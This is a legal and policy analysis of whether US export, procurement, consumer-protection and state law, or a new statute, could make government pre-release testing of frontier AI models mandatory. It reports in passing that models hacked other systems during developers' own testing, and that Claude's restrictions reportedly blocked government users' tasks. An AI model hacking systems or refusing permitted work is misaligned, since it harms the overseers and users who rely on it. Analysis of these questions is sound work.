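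The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations. Usually an exporter checks a public list to see whether an item needs a license for a particular destination. The bureau can also privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction, using what export lawyers call an is-informed letter.

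The bureau has often used such letters to stop shipments of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes before it published a wider restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found that the use of a letter was not new, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter applied to every foreign national in the world, and to models that had faced no export controls before.

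Lutnick cited two provisions. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of ECRA that deals with emerging technologies. It requires the secretary to control the export of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That wording closely fits an is-informed letter. But under subsection (a), several departments identify technologies essential to national security through a process that must include public notice and comment. The secretary's power to send a letter under this section therefore depends on the departments first identifying the technology.

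Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had taken that step and on what basis he could skip it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office). Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, testifying that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the order, since the formal sign-off by the State, Defense and Energy departments applies to license applications. But his answer does not explain how the two models came to be an identified technology.

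Lutnick's other authority was a regulation, section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work. The work must be for Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The regulation defines this work narrowly, as developing, running or repairing certain military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organization.

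A letter under this regulation could plausibly stop Anthropic from selling to a Chinese military intelligence agency. Lutnick's letter also stopped it from serving a hospital in Norway or letting a Canadian engineer in its own office use the model. The department could argue that the broad ban was necessary because Anthropic could not verify its users' identities, so a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as anyone. But Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence use he feared, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. Anthropic had little hope of getting a license, since the bureau reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial.

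### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Even if the department could control the models, it had to show that a foreigner who used one was receiving an export. The model weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control, while customers typed questions and got answers.

For foreigners in the United States, the department relied on the deemed export rule. Under the export regulations, any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled design to a visiting colleague from India has exported it to India. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

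Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay agree that a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights is probably receiving a release. Customers are a harder case because they never see the weights, the source code or the model's design. The Harvard essay calls treating their use as a release "a considerable stretch", citing the bureau's past statements. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

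The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough answers can reveal the technology, each answer may release a little of it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code, which people can hardly read. A determined engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, distillation should not make a chat with a model one.

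Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's authority "plausible". He thought export controls fit the weights most clearly, but a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers. His argument about the model's answers is more useful to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 told a user in another country how to build one, the answer might be controlled technology, and it would clearly have reached a foreigner. The department could then defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers.

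That theory would depend on whose account of the jailbreak was right. It also fits the letter badly, because Lutnick required a license for the two models by name and did not mention particular kinds of answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Rozenshtein published his article on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to work from Anthropic's description of it. He also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, so the two analyses differ less on the central question than they first seem to.

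Two other pieces of evidence support the doubters. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at companies from China and certain other countries that rent American computing power in overseas data centers. The bureau attached the license requirement to the chips in those data centers rather than declaring that renting a chip remotely is itself an export.

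Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described a mismatch in which access to a capability crosses the border but possession of the technology does not. On an ordinary reading of the regulations, Anthropic's customers were probably not receiving exports. But a judge might never have reached the question of how the regulations should be read.

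### How little a court could review

ECRA exempts the Commerce Department from most of the law that would invalidate the sample rule. Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under ECRA from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. These include the duty to invite public comment, the bans on unauthorized rules, sanctions and investigative demands, and section 706, on which the Supreme Court based its decision to end Chevron deference.

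A company can still ask a court to find that the department acted entirely outside its legal powers (ultra vires review). The leading example for ECRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. In 2020 the department put it on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports, because officials had concluded that it used forced labor. Changji denied this and also argued that the section of ECRA on the list refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not to human rights.

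The court refused to block the listing. It held that a challenger must show that the department plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. The judges repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". They also gave the department further deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

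They also relied on a catch-all clause, which lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" unless the law prohibits it. The wording is much like section 272(b) of NIST's law, but ECRA also tells the secretary to restrict exports, require licenses and enforce compliance, so its catch-all can extend compulsory powers that the act already grants.

Under this standard, several good arguments against the June order would be much weaker. The exclusion of object code, the 2016 explanation of "release" and the limits on military intelligence letters all come from the department's regulations, and the judges in *Changji* doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim at all. Changji had also cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the list's criteria, much as a critic of the June order might cite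 the Remote Access Security Act. The court answered that a bill might settle a dispute about existing law, and that an unenacted bill has no legal force.

A challenger would have a stronger argument under the statute. Section 4817 itself requires the government to identify a technology first, although the department could try to avoid this requirement by using the catch-all. The section also bars the secretary from using it to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", a list of exceptions in IEEPA, the law behind Trump's emergency tariffs. One exception protects "informational materials". Through this cross-reference, Congress applied that limit to the provision Lutnick cited, although the Harvard essay describes it as one that export regulations lack. The limit is a prohibition of the kind that *Changji* requires. It is an open question whether a model that writes answers on request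 counts as informational material.

One company, a startup called Legion LegalTech whose litigation software relied on Fable 5, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also raised the informational materials argument. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. A week later the department lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

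No judge therefore ruled on whether using a model is an export, so neither the department nor its critics can cite the episode as legal precedent. It still favors the department as a practical precedent, because an 18-day order can achieve its purpose before a court has time to hear a challenge.

### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the Anthropic order. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June executive order called for, and declined to publish it.

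The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, cites all these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they did, because the administration now influences which models come out, when, and who gets them first. The institute is also concerned about the secrecy. Without public rules, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, and outsiders would struggle to find out why.

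OpenAI's delay is better evidence for this argument than the Anthropic order. Officials used an existing statute against Anthropic, but OpenAI changed its plans after a request. Kessler made the connection at the July hearing. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

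The Center's argument has two weaknesses. The Center writes that it is "certain" OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but OpenAI was already sharing its plans with the government and might have accepted a 12-day delay anyway. The Center also says the Anthropic order contradicts the clause in Trump's executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing, but that clause does not affect powers under other laws, such as ECRA.

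Under a real licensing system, a company that releases its product without a license breaks the law, but OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The government would then have had to send OpenAI a separate letter, which would have had the same legal problems as Anthropic's and would still have covered only foreigners. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the two companies behaved that summer, but not a power that the Commerce Department holds. The Center itself acknowledges that the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress.

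### What export law could do for the sample rule

Suppose the developer that plans a 15 March release refuses to let CAISI test its model. The bureau could send it an is-informed letter on 14 March. If the developer could not check its users' nationality, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, as Anthropic did. With such a check, it could still release the model to Americans on schedule without breaking the letter's terms. The check would be awkward, since an American address does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, but the letter would then restrict the company's American business much less. Either way, the letter would not give CAISI access to the model.

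The bureau might go further and offer the developer an export license on condition that CAISI test the model first. This seems to be as close as export law comes to mandatory evaluation, and a company with many foreign customers would find it hard to refuse. But the condition would apply to foreign sales, so a developer content to sell only to Americans could decline the license and skip the test without being fined. The bureau would also have to justify the condition by some risk from exporting the model, which would be difficult if the danger were, for example, that an American criminal might use it against an American hospital.

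Anthropic did promise more testing during or soon after the negotiations. On 30 June it offered the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for evaluations. The June order probably helped produce those promises. But Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years before the order, and it presented the new standard it hoped to develop with officials and other companies as voluntary.

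CAISI gained no legal power from the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security is a separate part of the Commerce Department with its own statute, ECRA, and sharing a secretary with the bureau does not give NIST its licensing powers. Kessler told the House committee that assessing model risks was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. CAISI's findings could therefore become the evidence for a future letter, which gives developers a reason to take them seriously, but others would decide whether to act on them.

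The events leading to the order also suggest that the department lacked broader power. Sacks said officials first asked Anthropic to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, and the company could say no. Their complaint was about the safety of a product on sale to the American public. If a law had let the department set safety standards for such products, Lutnick would not have needed to treat a faulty safeguard as a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Just Security warned that, without broader safety regulation, the department might have no option except to issue more private, one-off directives.

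## Can voluntary testing become compulsory through contracts, promises or other regulators?

Officials who cannot order a test may still be able to put heavy pressure on developers to accept one, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Federal agencies can decline to buy from an untested developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a company that breaks its promises. States and other regulators can write a NIST document into their own rules. All these methods are backed by law, but those laws give NIST no power and leave some developers free to refuse testing.

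### Testing as a condition of sale

A federal agency can require a test before it buys a model, even without an AI statute, and a developer that wants the sale has to agree. The agency's power comes from federal purchasing laws and, once the developer signs, from the contract.

The Pentagon already buys AI this way. Since March 2025, it has used versions of Anthropic's Claude models built for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the security of each new model Anthropic supplies and evaluate the model before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

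Evaluation is close to mandatory for a company that wants the Pentagon's business, although the penalty for refusing is a lost sale. But the evaluators test the version the government is buying, for the government's intended uses, and their work does not delay the release of the public version.

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration could spread the practice to civilian agencies. If those agencies refused to buy any model until CAISI had tested it for 30 days, the developer that planned a 15 March release could still sell to the public and give CAISI the model that day, then start selling to the government in mid-April. If it did not want government customers, it could skip the test.

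### How hard a buyer can press

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how far officials may try to stretch this power. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

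On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and he signed the formal supply chain risk designation a few days later.

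Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Pentagon was using its buying power to remove a developer's safety limits, but it could also use that power to add one, such as a testing condition. A new defense secretary could drop that condition as easily as an earlier one had adopted it.

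### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, lets an agency head bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

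On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, put unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not an open argument about contract terms. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with the company.

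Lin also held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had violated section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act when they ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. The agencies had described their orders as ordinary choices among software products. Section 558(b) forbids sanctions without a delegation from Congress, and it would also block the sample rule.

The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on section 4713, which is broader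 than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

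The conflict comes partly from the difference in wording and partly from the judges' different understandings of the facts. In her order, Lin attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to its use of the ordinary commercial Claude, and noted that Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. She also treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the February measures that the company did not object to the military operation.

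On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

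If the September ruling survives, an agency head could make the same argument against a developer that refuses to let CAISI test its model. Officials might say the refusal leaves them unsure how the model will behave. They would first have to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which would be difficult when the agency could decline to buy the model. In California, the Pentagon answered that ordinary purchasing rules do not deal well enough with subcontractors. Even on the D.C. Circuit's reading, the power covers only the government's own systems and the work contractors do for the government, so the developer could continue selling to everyone else.

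### Holding a company to its word

The FTC has authority over companies even if they sell nothing to the government. It enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and applies to most businesses. Its staff can demand documents and testimony before the agency accuses anyone of breaking the law. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

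*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. About two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had sent them formal demands. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relayed details from an unnamed source, who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify.

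The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what it did. If a developer advertised that CAISI had tested its model and found no serious weakness, when CAISI had found several, the FTC could bring a case. But a developer that never mentioned testing would have made no claim for the FTC to check. Deception law can therefore give a cautious company a reason to promise less.

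The FTC can impose outside checks on a company, but only once it has a case against that company. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement required independent assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. A similar order could require an AI developer to undergo regular testing, perhaps by CAISI if CAISI agreed, but it would bind only that developer.

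The FTC has a stronger argument for a general testing duty under its power over "unfair" practices. A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing, as long as it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security. It could argue that releasing a model without checking whether it helps criminals break into hospital computers is just as careless.

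The FTC may also write rules that define unfair practices and include requirements to prevent them, and it can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly violate those rules. As written, this power is closer to the sample rule than anything in NIST's statutes. But the FTC would have to follow a slow procedure with hearings, and it would need evidence that releasing untested models was a widespread practice, which would be hard to find when the leading developers already let CAISI test theirs. A developer would also argue that a pre-release testing system is a new kind of power for a consumer protection agency and that the major questions doctrine requires clearer words from Congress. That argument would be at least as strong as it is against the Commerce Department. Even if the rule survived, it would belong to the FTC, and the Commerce Department could not write or enforce it.

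### When another lawmaker borrows a NIST document

Other government bodies can make NIST's voluntary advice compulsory by citing it in rules or contracts that bind companies. The Pentagon has done this for years with a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information. A standard contract clause requires defense contractors that handle such information to follow the publication, and the Pentagon is now phasing in a program under which outside assessors check many of these contractors. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may face a fraud suit for triple the government's losses. The publication gives NIST no power over these companies.

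A state can reach further because its laws do not depend on a contract. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system meant to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot correct. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

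The Texas law does not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance, but a company that follows neither it nor a comparable framework loses a useful defense. Because the law refers to the latest version of the guidance, NIST could change what companies need to do for that defense by revising its own document. NIST's influence depends on the state's legislators, who can remove the reference at any time.

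Another state might require developers to test frontier models using a NIST method before releasing them there. This duty would apply even to developers that had no federal contracts and had broken no promises. But the state could not order CAISI, a federal office, to run the tests, and NIST's framework contains no pass mark, so the state would have to set one. Congress could also override the state's law.

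### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on no statute and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four things companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models' abilities and behavior, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems, a problem that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed in connection with their own testing.

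Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord allows the measures to be turned into laws or regulations later.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline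 for finishing their work.

Dates help outsiders see who has kept a promise, but they do not provide a penalty for breaking one. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. None of the accord's four parts requires a company to admit government testers, and an auditor hired by a company may answer quite different questions from CAISI's. The FTC might indirectly enforce a small part of the accord. If a company falsely told its customers in January that an outside auditor had checked its controls, that could be deceptive.

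### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may urge a company to do something they cannot order it to do. But they break the law if they threaten to use their powers to punish or suppress speech they dislike, even when the threat is aimed at someone other than the speaker. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged those companies to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

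All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. They considered Vullo's power over the companies, her wording, whether the companies would have taken it as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The case was at an early stage, so the justices did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Some of the administration's dealings with AI companies would do badly under those factors. In his February post, Trump told Anthropic to be helpful while agencies phased out its products, or face "major civil and criminal consequences". The accord contains no such threat, but the companies know whom they are dealing with. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines, wrote the four-page memo the Pentagon used to justify Anthropic's designation.

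*Vullo* might not help a developer that just does not want to be tested, because the case protects speech, and declining to hand over a model looks more like a business decision than speech. The two Anthropic rulings disagree on this point. Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that a dispute over contract terms could not involve protected speech, and she stressed that Anthropic had publicly explained its reasons. The D.C. Circuit treated the dispute only as a refusal to accept a term. A developer that publicly criticized CAISI's tests and then lost its contracts would therefore have a better First Amendment case than one that refused testing without comment. Even then, the government could win by showing that it would have ended the contracts over the refusal alone.

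A developer that stayed quiet could still argue that officials had punished it without authority from Congress. Lin's order makes that argument easier in one respect, because she treated the part of Hegseth's social media post that banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic as a final agency action that a court could review. The government had asked her to disregard the ban, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant something he had no power to order. She treated the ban as final because he had stated it as a decision with immediate effect.

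Private requests are much harder to challenge. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, they issued no order that a judge could set aside, and the company complied. A developer has little reason to sue over such a request, especially if it expects to need a contract or an export license from the same government.

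## What would a statute have to say to make AI evaluation mandatory?

To make AI evaluation mandatory, a statute would have to require developers to have their models evaluated and penalize those that don't comply. A law that only authorized testing, or only told the Commerce Department to run a testing program, would still let companies refuse, as they can now. Congress would also have to decide which models the requirement covers, what testers may demand and what happens to a model that does badly.

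### Three versions of one clause

Suppose Congress wants to write CAISI's testing into law and is choosing among three clauses:

- CAISI "may evaluate models".
- The Commerce Secretary "shall establish an evaluation program".
- "No person shall release a covered model unless" its developer has given CAISI 30 days' access to it.

The words "may evaluate models" would give CAISI permission to do what it already does. Under that clause, a court could uphold its spending on evaluators, its agreements with developers and its tests of open-weight models, but probably not the sample rule. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without any power to obtain models, so the Commerce Department would struggle to argue that a power to evaluate them is useless without one. The clause would also do little to protect the office, since a secretary could stop the testing without breaking any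 law.

A statute saying that the secretary "shall establish an evaluation program" would impose a duty only on the secretary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, so someone with a concrete enough injury could successfully sue a secretary who refused to set up the program. Developers could still decline to take part, and the secretary would have complied with the statute even if none joined.

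The department would have a better argument for the sample rule under this wording. It could say that Congress would be unlikely to order a program and then let companies defeat it by refusing to take part. If the statute also had a general rulemaking clause, the department could cite it as authority to require access. Judge Smith reasoned similarly about the herring boats, but the fisheries law already let the government put observers on board. An AI developer would answer that Congress had seen a voluntary program running since 2024 and had chosen words that describe one, and the developer would probably win.

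Adding one sentence to the statute that requires developers to participate would make evaluation mandatory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department and require developers above a set computing threshold to take part.

A clause beginning "No person shall release a covered model unless" binds the developer directly. A developer that releases a model without meeting the condition has broken a statute, and the government does not have to infer the duty from the purposes of a measurement laboratory. The developer could still argue that its model is not covered, that a limited preview is not a release, or that the law is unconstitutional. A court could uphold a fine if the statute also had a penalty clause, and could order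 the developer to delay the release if the statute allowed injunctions.

The wording after "unless" is just as important. "Unless the developer has given CAISI 30 days' access" would make the sample rule law, while "unless CAISI has approved the model" would give CAISI a veto.

### The drug and nuclear templates

Congress has regulated new drugs with a conditional ban since 1938. Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, "no person shall introduce" a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The applicant must submit "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and effective, along with a list of its ingredients and a description of its manufacturing methods. The company runs the trials and must prove that the drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence.

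The penalty is in another part of the law. Section 331 of the same title of the U.S. Code lists shipping an article in violation of section 355 among its prohibited acts, and later sections punish those acts with fines and prison. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* (2014) also lists refusing to let officials see or copy certain records. Prosecutors used these provisions in 1965, when they brought criminal charges in New York over a new drug that the defendants had allegedly shipped in 1962 without an approved application, according to an appeals court opinion by Judge McLean.

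Drug law also states what happens to a product that fails. Under the FDA regulation *Refusal to approve an NDA* (eCFR), the agency "will refuse to approve" a new drug application on listed grounds and must notify the company that it can seek a hearing. The company can then go to court. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Gasch considered an appeal from a company whose drug the FDA had rejected, without a hearing, for lack of substantial evidence that it was safe and effective.

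Nuclear law goes further and covers reactors that a company builds for its own use. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), which contains the licensing part of the Atomic Energy Act, bars anyone in the United States from manufacturing, possessing, using or selling a nuclear reactor "except under and in accordance with a license issued by the Commission", now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company that built a reactor only to power its own factory would therefore need a license.

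Under the act, a commercial licensee must be equipped to follow, and agree to follow, whatever safety standards the commission "may by rule establish", and must agree to supply the technical data the commission considers necessary. The commission must refuse a license if it believes issuing one would be "inimical" to national security or public health and safety. Reactor operators must report certain accidents immediately, and the commission may revoke a license if they do not.

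The choice between these templates matters for AI because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other systems during the companies' own testing. A ban on releasing untested models, like the one in drug law, would not have applied to those tests. A ban on operating unlicensed models, like the one in nuclear law, could have, but it would also involve the government in a company's research from an early stage. For research reactors, the Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to impose only the minimum regulation that its other duties permit.

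Mark and Scher add a third precedent, aviation, in which the government certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies that the manufacturer can build copies of it. AI would need little of that second check because every copy of a model's weights is identical. But developers often update a model after release, so a statute would have to specify how large a change requires another test.

None of these templates solves the problem of what to measure. Regulators had decades to work out what makes a clinical trial convincing, but evaluators of AI models agree much less about which results show that a model is safe. This matters more for a law that requires approval than for one that requires only access.

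### The parts of a working mandate

A mandate needs more than a prohibition, and most of the other parts are there to stop a particular way of avoiding it.

| Part of the statute | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| A named agency | Several offices claim the job, or none does |
| A definition of covered developers and models | Companies cannot tell whether the law applies to them |
| A duty on the developer | Testing stays voluntary |
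| Power to obtain access and records | A developer offers only the public version of its model |
| Power to set tests by rule | The tests in the statute go out of date |
| A stated consequence of failing | A developer releases the model anyway |
| Penalties and an enforcer | Refusal costs less than delay |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets or hacking methods leak |
| Court review | A mistaken decision stands |
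| Money and staff | The deadline passes before testers finish |

Naming the agency is the simplest part of the statute, but the Commerce Department has already renamed CAISI since creating it. Congress would therefore do better to give the power to the Commerce Secretary, or to an official whose post the statute creates, and require whoever holds it to act through the office.

Defining a covered model is much harder. Biden's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that is easy to check but already looks too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold used alone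 could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and that he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

Congress could let the agency change the threshold, but it should allow the agency to lower it as well as raise it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, lets a Commerce Department official raise its 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. The same section requires the official to choose a level that captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

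Other measures have their own gaps. Kaplan examined pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training but does not reflect the later stage, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Under the classified assessment in the June 2026 executive order, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A statute could set a computing threshold, so that most companies would know whether they are covered, and let the agency add a model below the threshold after testing and written notice.

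It would help if the statute said expressly that the agency defines these terms, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a vague term. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* recommends explicit authority with some flexibility, partly because few members of Congress know enough about AI to write detailed rules themselves. Leaving definitions to the agency can also cause delay. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

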